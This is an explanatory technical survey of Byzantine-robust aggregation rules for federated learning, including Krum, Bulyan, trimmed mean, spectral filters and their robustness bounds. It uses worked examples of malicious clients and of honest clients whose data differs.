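For the seven clients, the geometric median is about (0.87, 1.02). Clients 6 and 7 pull it slightly to the left of the honest average, but moving farther away, for example by sending (−600, 1) instead of (−6, 1), would hardly change the result.

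The geometric median is also a weighted average in which each update's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the median. Clients 6 and 7 each get about 0.6% of the weight, compared with 14% in the plain average. Because the weights depend on the median itself, the server starts with a guess, calculates the weights, takes the weighted average as its next guess, and repeats.

Computing the geometric median takes longer than computing a single average. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on handwritten digits in which it took 127 seconds, against 62 for Krum and about 50 for the median of each parameter. But each step of the computation needs only a weighted sum, which secure aggregation can provide. RFA, a version of the geometric median for federated learning, needs just three such sums.

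### Choosing f

Four of these rules need a value for f:

| Rule | What it keeps | What the server must choose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | one update | f | a distance for every pair |
| Multi-Krum | the m lowest-scoring updates | f and m | a distance for every pair |
| Minimum diameter averaging | the tightest group of n − f | f | a check of every possible group |
| FABA | the n − f left after the removals | f | f passes over the updates |
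| FLAME | a majority cluster, shortened and blurred | noise settings | an angle for every pair |
| FoolsGold | all, with less weight for similar ones | no value of f | an angle for every pair |
| Geometric median | all, with less weight for distant ones | when to stop repeating | several weighted averages |

The server has no reliable way to know f, which Shi and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using Multi-Krum and FABA in practice. If the server sets f too low, it keeps some malicious updates. In the seven-client example, if the server sets f = 1, Multi-Krum keeps n − f = 6 updates. These have to include client 6's, which moves the average from (1, 1) to (−0.17, 1).

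Flower's Multi-Krum sets f to 0 by default, which makes it a version of Krum that ignores only the farthest update when it scores each client. In the seven-client example, it would choose client 3, the honest client nearest to clients 6 and 7.

Setting f too high is also a problem, because Multi-Krum with m = n − f, minimum diameter averaging and FABA all drop exactly f updates in every round, even if every client is honest. Xia and colleagues suggest starting with few removals and increasing the number if there seem to be more attackers, but do not say how the server would notice them. FLAME can drop a different number in each round, including none.

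Weighting the kept updates can also increase the influence of an attacker who gets past the filter. By default, Flower weights the updates it keeps by the number of examples each client reports, which the server cannot verify. Shi and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious clients exploit such weights by lying about how much data they have. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues give every client the same weight, but a village clinic then has as much influence as a large cancer centre.

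## How do dimension-based rules drop values one parameter at a time?

The two main dimension-based rules, the median and the trimmed mean, process one parameter at a time, using the n values that the clients send for it. Yin and colleagues studied both rules. Krum and FABA, by contrast, keep or drop a client's whole update.

### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median (a coordinate is one entry in a list of numbers), the server sorts the n values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The medians for all the parameters make up the combined update.

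For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server does the following for each parameter:

1. It sorts the n values.
2. It drops the f largest and the f smallest.
3. It averages the n − 2f values that are left.

With the seven clients and f = 2, the two rules give the same result:

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values | −6, −6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.3 |
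| Median | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Left after trimming | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Both return (0.9, 1.0), while clients 1 to 5 average (1, 1). Trimming removes two values from each end, so it drops the two −6s at the bottom but also 1.1 and 1.2, from clients 4 and 2, at the top. This pulls the result slightly toward clients 6 and 7. More extreme values wouldn't increase the pull. If clients 6 and 7 sent −600 instead, the server would drop those values too and return the same result.

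The trimmed mean ranges from the plain average to the median, depending on f. With f = 0 it is the plain average, and with seven clients and f = 3 it keeps only one value, the median. Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the trimmed mean requires the share trimmed from each end to be at least the share of Byzantine clients, and the guarantee weakens if the server trims far more than that. The median needs no estimate of f, which helps when the server has no reliable way to get one.

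Yin and colleagues tested both rules on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, split randomly among 40 machines. Two of the machines reversed their labels, so that a 0 counted as a 9 and a 1 as an 8, and then trained normally. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 88.0% without an attack to 76.8%. Under the same attack, it was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attackers sent moderate values, so the rules did more than protect against extreme ones. However, only 5% of the machines were Byzantine and the data was IID, which is about the easiest setting for these rules.

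Yin and colleagues also proposed taking the median just once. Each machine trains its own model to completion, and the server takes the median of every parameter across the finished models, which greatly reduces communication. Their proof covers only quadratic loss functions and assumes that each honest machine's training problem has a single best solution. Neural networks do not meet that condition, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes. The same position in two finished networks may therefore hold parameters with different roles.

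### Keeping part of an update

In the seven-client example, the three values left after trimming come from clients 1, 3 and 5 for the first parameter, and from clients 1, 6 and 7 for the second. If clients 6 and 7 are hospitals with unusual patients, the model still learns from them on parameters where their values are close to the other clients' values.

Dimension-based rules can also cope with faults that are spread across all the clients. Most work on Byzantine clients assumes that the bad values all belong to the same few clients. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) treats this as a special case of a broader model, where the bad values for each parameter may come from different clients. Suppose seven clients train a model with seven parameters, and a hardware fault corrupts one value in every update, a different parameter for each client. A server that uses Krum then has to apply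 a corrupted update. But six of the seven values for each parameter are good, so the median is either a good value or lies between good values.

Dimension-based rules also take less work than distance-based ones because the server measures no distances between clients. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the server's work for both rules grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters. In a Gboard round with 6,500 phones, sorting takes about 80,000 comparisons per parameter, while Krum's 21 million distances would take 21 million subtractions per parameter. The server can also divide the parameters among several machines. When cryptography conceals the updates, however, dimension-based rules take more work than distance-based ones.

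Taking the median of each parameter can also give higher accuracy than Krum. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared eight defences under seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with the data split very unevenly among clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). Krum's average accuracy was between 26% and 28%, lower than the median's. Part of the gap is probably because Krum uses only one client's update in each round, which wastes the most information when each client holds only a few classes.

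### What happens to the relations between parameters

Three honest clients with different data send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each raising a different parameter. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which raises all three parameters. But for each parameter the values are 0, 0 and 1, so the median is 0 and the combined update is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives the same result.

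No client sent (0, 0, 0), and no weighted average of the three updates could produce it either, because the entries of any such average add up to 1. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two conditions that separate these cases:

- Box validity requires the result to lie in the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the honest updates.
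- Convex validity requires it to lie in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

In the example, the box is a cube and (0, 0, 0) is one of its corners. The hull is the flat triangle with the three updates as its corners, and (0, 0, 0) is outside it. The median and the trimmed mean satisfy box validity whenever the number of Byzantine clients is within the limit, because the result for each parameter lies between honest values, but they do not guarantee convex validity.

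Convex validity would be a stronger guarantee, but it needs too many clients to be practical except for very small models. The construction in the same paper requires the number of clients to be more than d + 1 times the number of Byzantine clients, where d is the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need over a million clients in a round to withstand one attacker.

The median of each parameter also depends on the choice of axes, as Grübel (1996) pointed out in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*. If one axis ran along the direction (1, 1, 1), all three updates would have the same value on it, about 0.58. The median would keep that value, and the model would move. The geometric median does not depend on the axes, because rotating them leaves distances unchanged. In a neural network the axes are the parameters, and there is no particular reason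 to think honest clients agree along those axes.

Dimension-based rules ignore how parameters relate to one another, and an attacker can exploit this. Tripathi and colleagues describe an update that is off by a small amount in every parameter and by a large amount in total. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest values for each have a standard deviation of 0.01. An update that is 0.01 below the honest average in every parameter looks ordinary in each one, yet its total distance from the average is 10. A distance-based rule would not catch it either, since a typical honest update is also about 10 from the average. The attacker's deviations all push the same way, so they don't cancel out as the honest ones largely do.

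### One changed parameter among a million

Distance-based rules have the opposite weakness. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) explains that a single distance cannot distinguish many small differences from one large one. That is why, in the earlier example, an update with one value off by 5 looked more normal than an honest update.

How far off that one value can be is easy to work out in a simple case. Let s be the standard deviation of the honest values for each of the d parameters, and suppose that the attacker copies the honest average but adds b to one parameter. The expected squared distances are

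between two honest updates: 2 · d · s²

between the attacker's update and an honest one: d · s² + b²

The attacker's update is closer whenever b is less than s · √d. b can be up to 10 standard deviations in a model with 100 parameters, and up to 1,000 in a model with a million. For s = 0.01, 1,000 standard deviations is a change of 10. Distance therefore gives less protection against this attack as models grow.

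Krum makes the attack more effective. The attacker's update has the smallest distances to its neighbours, so it gets the lowest score, and the server applies it without averaging it with the others. The chosen parameter therefore moves by the full b, whereas averaging 100 clients' updates would move it by a hundredth of that. One parameter can matter a lot because many classifiers have a final layer with one number per class that the model adds to that class's score. Raising one of these numbers far enough makes the model predict that class for nearly every input.

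More broadly, the 2018 paper argues that proving that training converges is not enough, because a large network can converge to many different models, some of them bad.

### Bulyan

The same paper's remedy is Bulyan, which applies a distance-based rule first and a dimension-based one afterwards:

1. The server selects n − 2f updates by running Krum repeatedly, as in the first version of Multi-Krum.
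2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values, keeps the n − 4f values closest to that median and averages them.

With n = 11 and f = 2, the server selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter. If the two Byzantine clients copy the honest average but add 5 to one parameter, Krum may well select both of their updates. The other five selected updates are honest, so the median for that parameter is an honest value, as are the three values nearest to it, and the server drops both altered values.

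Unlike the trimmed mean, Bulyan's second step removes the values farthest from the median, even if they are all on one side. If the server applied this step directly to the seven-client example and kept five values per parameter, it would drop both −6s for the first parameter. The result would be (1, 1) instead of (0.9, 1.0).

Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so it needs at least eleven when f = 2. With only seven, the server would select three updates and then have to average −1 values for each parameter, which is impossible.

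A slightly different version of the rule makes it clearer where the minimum number of clients comes from. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values, which means five and one for eleven clients with f = 2. The server must select at least 2f + 1 updates so that honest ones outnumber Byzantine ones. Before the last of those selections, it has already removed 2f updates from the pool, and Krum's proof requires at least 2f + 3 to remain. The minimum is therefore 4f + 3, or 11 when f is 2. With the 2018 counts, the last run of Krum chooses from only five updates, fewer than the seven its proof requires.

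The requirement is expensive compared with the other rules:

| Rule | Fewest clients for f Byzantine ones | Most it withstands among 10 | Most it withstands among 100 | Values used per parameter (n = 11, f = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2f + 1 | 4 | 49 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 4 | 49 | 7 |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | 1 | 24 | 3 |

Bulyan also discards many values. The experiments in the 2018 paper used 30 honest workers and 9 Byzantine ones, the minimum total for f = 9. The server selects 21 of the 39 updates and then averages just three values for each parameter, while the trimmed mean would average 21. With the minimum number of clients for a given f, Bulyan always averages three values, however large that number is. Because Bulyan starts with Krum, the server's work again grows with the square of the number of clients.

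Tripathi and colleagues note that Bulyan, which combines the two steps, inherits both Krum's trouble with honest clients whose data differs and the trimmed mean's failure to account for relations between parameters. Its update is still a list of separately chosen values, so it may not match what any client sent. Tripathi and colleagues add that small groups may not meet the requirement of 4f + 3 clients, where f is the number of Byzantine clients. Ten hospitals could use Bulyan to withstand one Byzantine member, but they would need an eleventh to withstand two.

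## What do the robustness guarantees prove, and what do they assume?

A requirement such as Krum's minimum of 2f + 3 clients only determines when a guarantee applies. The quality of the trained model also depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another.

### Krum's original guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's guarantee for honest clients that all sample the same data. If the honest values for each of the d parameters have a standard deviation of s, an honest gradient typically lies s·√d away from the true gradient g. The guarantee holds if n is greater than 2f + 2 and

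C · s · √d < ‖g‖

where C depends only on n and f:

C² = 2 · (n − f + (f·(n − f − 2) + f²·(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

With 20 clients and f = 4, C is 9.55, so the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than about a tenth of the true gradient's length.

Under this condition, Krum's output, averaged over the random choice of examples, lies within C·s·√d of g. Any vector that close to g is less than 90 degrees from it, so on average the model moves in a direction that reduces the loss. This is true even if the attackers see every honest gradient and coordinate the gradients they send.

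The condition gets harder to meet as the model grows, because s·√d grows with d and the true gradient need not grow at the same rate. In the earlier example with a million parameters and s = 0.01, s·√d is 10, so the true gradient has to be longer than 95. Larger batches help only slowly, and each client would need a batch about 9,100 times larger for the guarantee to cover a gradient of length 1.

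It also gets harder as training converges. Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks toward zero, while honest gradients still differ because each client draws different examples. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to influence which update Krum picks. The loss can also be flat where it is high, so reaching such a region does not guarantee a good model.

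C grows with the number of clients, although more honest clients ought to make the server's job easier. With 100 clients and the same proportion of attackers (f = 20), C is 36. The growth comes from crude steps in the proof, such as adding up the possible errors for every client Krum might choose, honest or Byzantine, although Krum chooses only one. The Byzantine clients account for most of that sum. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller C would do, and a newer way of measuring robustness shows that it would.

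### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's output with the average of the updates that the honest clients actually sent. Call the output F and the honest average h. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F − h‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖V_i − h‖² over the honest clients)

for any n updates, whichever n − f of them are honest. In words, the squared error of the rule is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The smallest κ that works is the rule's robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. The definition involves no probability and does not require clients to hold similar data.

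In the seven-client example, if clients 1 to 5 are honest, their spread is 0.06. The median of each parameter gives (0.9, 1.0), with a squared error of 0.01, so the ratio of error to spread is 0.17. But the bound also has to hold if clients 6 and 7 are honest hospitals and clients 2 and 4 are the attackers. The honest average is then (−1.86, 0.96) and the spread is 11.4. Krum still returns (1, 1), with a squared error of 8.2 and a ratio of 0.71. Although this ratio is low, Krum raises the first parameter when the honest clients would on average lower it. A small κ limits the error only relative to the honest clients' disagreement, so when they disagree a lot, the permitted error is large enough to reverse the direction of the update.

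No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f = 4 and 20 clients each send one number, with sixteen sending 0 and four sending 1. If the four clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest clients all sent 0, so the spread is zero and the rule has to return exactly 0. But the Byzantine clients may be four of those that sent 0, in which case the honest average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same numbers, and its squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the spread, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 4/12.

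The table gives this lower bound and the best upper bounds on κ for a round with 20 clients. Krum's bounds apply to the version that counts n − f − 1 neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps n − f updates.

| Rule | Bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.35 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Median of each parameter; geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.5 | 7.1 | 36 |
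| Krum, 2023 bound | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 18 |
| Krum, 2026 bound | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.2 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| Multi-Krum | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 1.9 | 4.4 | 17.3 |

With few attackers, the trimmed mean has by far the best bound. The medians and Krum do not improve in the same way. In a small example, twenty honest clients send one number each, ten of them −1 and ten of them 1, so the honest average is 0 and the spread is 1. A single attacker sends 1. Eleven of the 21 values are then 1, so the median and Krum both return 1. The squared error equals the spread, so κ is at least 1 for both rules, even with one attacker. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops one value from each end and returns about 0.05. Nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its neighbours before the rule runs, can remove this weakness in the medians and Krum.

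In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published the first bound on Multi-Krum's κ and slightly improved the bound for Krum. They describe the Multi-Krum result as the first proof that the method is robust. The earlier guarantee by Farhadkhani and colleagues compares the error with the largest distance between two honest updates, while κ compares it with their average spread.

The new bound depends on how many updates Multi-Krum keeps. With 20 clients and f = 4, it improves on Krum's bound only when the server keeps at least ten updates, and it falls to 4.4 when the server keeps sixteen. When attackers are very rare, the improvement starts once the server keeps updates from about 17% of the clients. Flower keeps one update by default, so its default setting gets no improvement over Krum's bound.

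Bareilles and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound on κ as its actual value. They constructed difficult cases to find how large κ must be. In the case for Multi-Krum, twelve honest clients send 0, four honest clients send −1 and four attackers send a value just under 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest clients at −1 are, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers and drops those four honest clients. It returns about 0.25 when the honest average is −0.25, which makes κ at least 1.33. A similar construction shows that Krum's κ is at least 1.29.

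With 20 clients and f = 4, Krum's κ is between 1.29 and 7.8 and Multi-Krum's is between 1.33 and 4.4. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not yet prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case, though it has a lower upper bound and has done better in experiments. The exact coefficients of the medians and the trimmed mean are also unknown, so the table does not rank the rules reliably.

For Krum, even the loose upper bound improves on the original guarantee. If the honest gradients are independent draws from the same distribution, a κ of 7.8 lowers the factor C from 9.55 to about 2.7. C stays near 2.7 as the number of clients grows if the proportion of attackers stays the same.

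### From one round to a trained model

A bound on each round's error leads to a bound on the final model. Allouah and colleagues analyse a simple form of training in which every honest client computes one gradient per round on all its data, and the server applies a rule with a known κ. Let G² be a bound, for every possible model, on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. Let L be a bound on how quickly the gradients change as the model changes. The server takes steps of size 1/L for T rounds and returns the model whose combined update was shortest. For that model

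‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

where g is now the gradient of the honest clients' average loss.

The second term is inversely proportional to the number of training rounds, but the first does not shrink as training continues. If f is at least 1, κ is above zero, so the first term disappears only if G is zero, which means that the honest clients all have the same gradient at every model.

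The guarantee is fairly weak. With 20 clients and f = 4, the first term is about 18G² for Multi-Krum and 31G² for Krum. The theorem therefore allows training with Multi-Krum to stall at a model where g has length about 4G. The honest clients would mostly agree on how to improve that model, since their gradients typically differ from g by at most about G. Training probably does better in most cases, but the theorem does not prove it.

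Computing a gradient on all the data in every round takes a lot of computation, so Allouah and colleagues also cover clients that use random batches. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, which smooths out the sampling noise. The error due to this noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The remaining error is at most 36κG² on average and comes from lasting differences between the clients' data, which momentum cannot smooth out.

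### An error that no algorithm can avoid

Some of this remaining error is unavoidable. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extend an earlier result which implies that no algorithm can guarantee to bring ‖g‖² below

¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

For small proportions of attackers this is roughly proportional to (f/n)·G².

To see where the limit comes from, suppose 20 clients train a model with a single parameter θ, and f = 4. Sixteen clients have a loss that is lowest at θ = 0, with gradient θ, and the other four have a loss that is lowest at θ = 1, with gradient θ − 1. If those four are Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients is θ = 0. If four of the sixteen are Byzantine instead, the best model is θ = 0.25. In both cases the attackers follow the protocol on invented data, so the server receives the same gradients in every round and ends up with the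 same model.

The safest choice is halfway between the two, at 0.125. The honest gradient there has length 0.125 in either case, so its squared length is 0.0156. The formula gives the same value, a twelfth of G² = 0.1875. A longer training run or a better aggregation rule would not help, because the clients send the same updates in both cases. To do better, the server would need some other evidence about who is honest.

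Researchers often call a rule optimal when its guarantee depends on f/n and G² in the same way as this limit, even if the constant factors differ. The trimmed mean is optimal in this sense as long as f/n is bounded away from a half, but with 20 clients and f = 4 its guarantee is 10.7G² and the limit is 0.083G².

### How many Byzantine clients are too many?

These guarantees assume that the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean stays below some fixed G², whatever the model's parameters. Allouah and colleagues show that this can fail even for least-squares regression. Suppose two clients fit a line y = θx, each with one data point. The first client's point is (1, 0), which gives the gradient θ. The second client's point is (0, 1), where the prediction is 0 for every θ, so its gradient is always 0. The average squared distance of the two gradients from their mean is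 θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

They therefore use a weaker assumption, which lets the differences grow with the gradient:

average squared distance between honest gradients and g ≤ G² + r · ‖g‖²

(Their own notation for r is B².) Under this assumption, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + r)

The limit on the fraction of Byzantine clients is the usual half when r is 0. It falls to a third at r = 1, a quarter at r = 2 and a tenth at r = 8. If four of 20 clients are Byzantine, no guarantee is possible once r reaches 3.

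The proof uses three groups of clients to show why an honest majority is no longer enough. One group of f clients has a steep loss that is lowest at some point z, and another group of f clients has an equally steep loss that is lowest at 0. The remaining n − 2f clients are honest, and their loss is lowest at 0 but nearly flat, so their gradients are tiny. The result depends almost entirely on the two steep groups, and the server cannot tell which of them is Byzantine. If f/n is at or above the limit, the flat losses can be made arbitrarily flat and z moved arbitrarily far away without violating the assumption, so the error has no upper bound.

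In practice r could be large. Allouah and colleagues show that, for convex losses, the assumption holds with r = 2R − 1, where R is the steepest curvature of any client's loss divided by the flattest curvature of the average loss. If R is 10, r is 19, which would put the limit below 5%. The formula is general, so a particular problem may satisfy the assumption with a much smaller r.

The guarantees for actual rules hold only for r well below the theoretical limit, which is 3 with 20 clients and f = 4. The convergence theorem for this setting requires κ·r to be less than 1, and the known bounds on κ meet that requirement only if r is below 0.13 for Krum, 0.23 for Multi-Krum and 0.38 for the trimmed mean. Training also slows down by a factor of 1 − κr in the theorem, and Allouah and colleagues saw a slowdown in their experiments.

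They also tested how many attackers the rules could withstand. Ten honest clients trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, each with images of only one digit. Between one and nine Byzantine clients sent gradients with the sign reversed. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each combined with nearest neighbour mixing, all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The limit of a half does not explain these failures. However, one digit per client is an extreme split, and the experiment does not show where the rules would fail if the clients' data differed less.

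### Does the error grow with the number of parameters?

The bounds on κ do not contain d, yet Zhu and colleagues report that the errors of the median of each parameter, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can all grow with √d. Both results are correct, because the papers measure the spread of the honest updates differently.

The bounds on κ use the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the parameters. Zhu and colleagues instead use the largest variance in any single direction. The variance in a direction is calculated from how far each update extends along it.

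In the example with a million parameters and s = 0.01, the total variance is 100, so an honest update's typical distance from the mean is 10. If the errors in different parameters are independent, the variance in any one direction is only 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01. An error of 10 in the rule's output would equal that typical distance but would be 1,000 times, or √d times, the standard deviation in any one direction.

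The second measure matters for the attack described earlier, in which small shifts in every parameter add up. If attackers shift the combined update by 0.001 in each of the million parameters, it moves by a distance of 1. That is only a tenth of the typical honest distance of 10, but it is 100 times the honest standard deviation in the direction of the shift. A rule that examined this direction would have a good chance of detecting the attack.

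The measures are equal when all the honest variation lies in one direction, and they differ by a factor of d when that variation is the same in every direction. A guarantee based on the first measure therefore provides little assurance against an attack that adds up many small shifts.

### Spectral filters

Spectral filters look for the direction in which the updates vary most. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe the standard version:

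1. The server finds the direction with the largest variance.
2. It measures how far each update is from the average along that direction.
3. It removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to that distance, so the farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats these steps until the largest variance falls below a threshold or it reaches a set number of passes, and then averages the remaining updates.

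The method works because attackers who move the average must also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the clients is Byzantine, they can move the average by δ only if their updates are about δ/ε from the honest average, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.2, moving the average by 1 adds about 5. If no direction has a large variance, the attackers cannot have moved the average far.

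In the seven-client example, the variance is largest along the first parameter. The average there is −1, and clients 6 and 7 are 5 away from it, so the server always removes them in the first pass. Clients 1 to 5 are about 2 away, so each has about a 40% chance of being removed too. A large federation can tolerate losing some honest updates this way, but a group of seven loses a lot of its data.

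The standard filter is also slow, because finding the direction exactly involves a table of d² numbers, or a trillion for a model with a million parameters. To set the threshold, the server has to know how much honest updates normally vary, which is difficult without clean data. An attack called HiDRA exploits the threshold by placing malicious updates just below it.

Lee and colleagues' RandEigen solves both problems. It randomly projects each update onto a much shorter list, roughly 1,400 numbers for a model with a million parameters, while approximately preserving distances. It then estimates the direction from the short lists and removes the corresponding full updates. Instead of using the threshold, it stops when the largest variance has almost stopped changing between passes. Its running time, like the median's, is roughly proportional to the number of clients times the number of parameters.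 With 1,000 parameters, it was about 15 times faster than earlier filters, and with over 8,000 it was more than 300 times faster.

In experiments, RandEigen countered ten attacks, including HiDRA, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof covers only cases where less than a twelfth of the clients are Byzantine, although the method still worked with 20%. The bound on the average error does not depend on the number of parameters, d. With a twelfth of the clients Byzantine, it is about 116 times the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. With 1%, it is 900 times, presumably because of how the proof works, since fewer attackers should do less damage. The older rules' bounds grow with √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters, so the proved advantage over them is modest. It is much larger for a model with a billion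 parameters, where √d is over 30,000.

Lee and colleagues add that an attack might achieve its goal without biasing any single round much. A bound on the bias does not rule out such an attack, even if the bound's constant is small.

Small federations also gain less from filtering than the √d comparison suggests. Sixteen honest updates can differ from one another in at most fifteen independent directions, however many parameters the model has, so at least one direction contains at least a fifteenth of their total variance. In the example with a million parameters, that is about 6, compared with the 0.0001 one would measure with a very large number of clients. Attackers can hide malicious changes within this variance, so the measure of spread a guarantee uses matters little for ten or twenty hospitals, but much more for a round with thousands of phones.

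*Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) shows a similar effect for a spectral filter under more realistic conditions, where clients hold different data and take several local steps between uploads, and the server selects only some of them in each round. The analysis assumes that fewer than a quarter of the selected clients are Byzantine. The remaining error has two parts, both proportional to the number of local steps. One comes from computing gradients on batches and grows with d/K, where d is the number of parameters and K is the number of clients selected. With a million parameters and 20 clients, d/K is 50,000. This part disappears if clients use all their data for every step.

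The other part of the error bound comes from differences between the clients' data and does not depend on the proportion of Byzantine clients.

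## What happens when honest clients differ and nobody attacks?

Error caused by differences between the clients' data can remain even when no client is Byzantine. In the seven-client example, clients 1 to 5 send updates close to (1, 1), and clients 6 and 7 both send (−6, 1).

### Attackers or clinics

Suppose the model estimates how ill a patient is, and its first parameter is the weight it gives to a low blood-oxygen reading. Clients 1 to 5 are hospitals near sea level, where a low reading is a warning sign, so training on their data raises the weight.

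Clients 6 and 7 could belong to an attacker who wants the model to overlook patients short of oxygen. In that case, only the five hospitals are honest, and the right combined update is their average, (1, 1).

But clients 6 and 7 could be clinics high in the mountains, where healthy people have lower readings. A low reading is much weaker evidence of illness there, so training on the clinics' data lowers the weight. All seven clients are then honest, and the right combined update is the average of all seven updates, (−1, 1).

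The updates are the same in both cases, so a rule that only compares them gives the same result. With f = 2 where a rule needs it, the results are:

| Rule | Combined update | Distance from (1, 1), right if 6 and 7 are attackers | Distance from (−1, 1), right if they are clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, minimum diameter averaging, FABA | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
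| FLAME, before it adds noise | (0.97, 0.97) | 0.04 | 1.97 |
| Median of each parameter, trimmed mean | (0.9, 1.0) | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | (0.87, 1.02) | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Every rule except the plain average raises the weight. If clients 6 and 7 are clinics, that is the wrong direction.

A better rule of the same kind would make the same mistake, because the robustness guarantees require it. The updates from clients 1 to 5 have a spread of 0.06. If clients 6 and 7 might be Byzantine, a rule with robustness coefficient κ must return a point whose squared distance from (1, 1) is at most 0.06κ. Lowering the weight would mean returning a point more than 1 away from (1, 1), which is possible only if κ is above 16.7. For seven clients and f = 2, the proved bounds on κ are 6.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for Multi-Krum, 10 for Krum and 11.1 for the two medians. All of these are below 16.7,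 so none of these rules can lower the weight, even when all seven clients are honest.

The cost of the mistake is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the first parameter is now 0, each client's update is the change that would suit its own data best, and its error is the squared distance between the parameter and its preferred value. The average errors are then:

| First parameter | Hospitals 1 to 5 | Clinics 6 and 7 | All seven |
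|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before the round | 1.0 | 36 | 11.0 |
| −1, after plain averaging | 4.0 | 25 | 10.0 |
| 1, after Krum | 0.02 | 49 | 14.0 |

One shared parameter cannot suit both groups. Averaging makes the five hospitals worse off, and they might well prefer Krum's model. But federated learning usually aims to reduce the average error over all clients, and Krum leaves that error higher than it was before the round.

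More rounds do not correct the mistake. When the parameter moves, all seven clients' next updates change by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same and Krum chooses client 1 again. That client's update is now zero, so training stops with the parameter at 1. In a neural network the distances change as the model learns, but a client with unusual data will often keep sending unusual updates.

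### Two ways to miss the average

Even without attackers, a rule can fail by choosing an update that represents few clients besides its sender, or by leaving out the same clients round after round.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which an odd number of honest workers hold the values −1 and +1 alternately. With 21 workers, eleven hold −1 and ten hold +1, so the mean is about −0.05. Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1, because one more worker holds −1 than +1. Every worker's value is about 1 away from the mean, so choosing any single worker's value would be inaccurate.

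If the server draws different clients in each round, this first failure may do limited damage. When the two sides are equally common in the population, each wins about half the rounds, and the errors largely cancel if the steps are small, though the model still moves back and forth more than it should. Tripathi and colleagues say Krum may similarly oscillate between groups of honest clients.

The errors do not cancel when one group is larger. Suppose 70% of the clients in a large population send 1, the other 30% send −1, and the server draws 21 clients per round. The median is −1 only if at least eleven of the 21 come from the smaller group, which happens in about 2.6% of rounds. Over many rounds the median therefore averages about 0.95, while the true mean is 0.4. In a hospital federation where every client takes part in every round, the median would always be 1.

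Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must not only choose an honest worker but also choose each honest worker about equally often. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, call the failure to do so selection bias.

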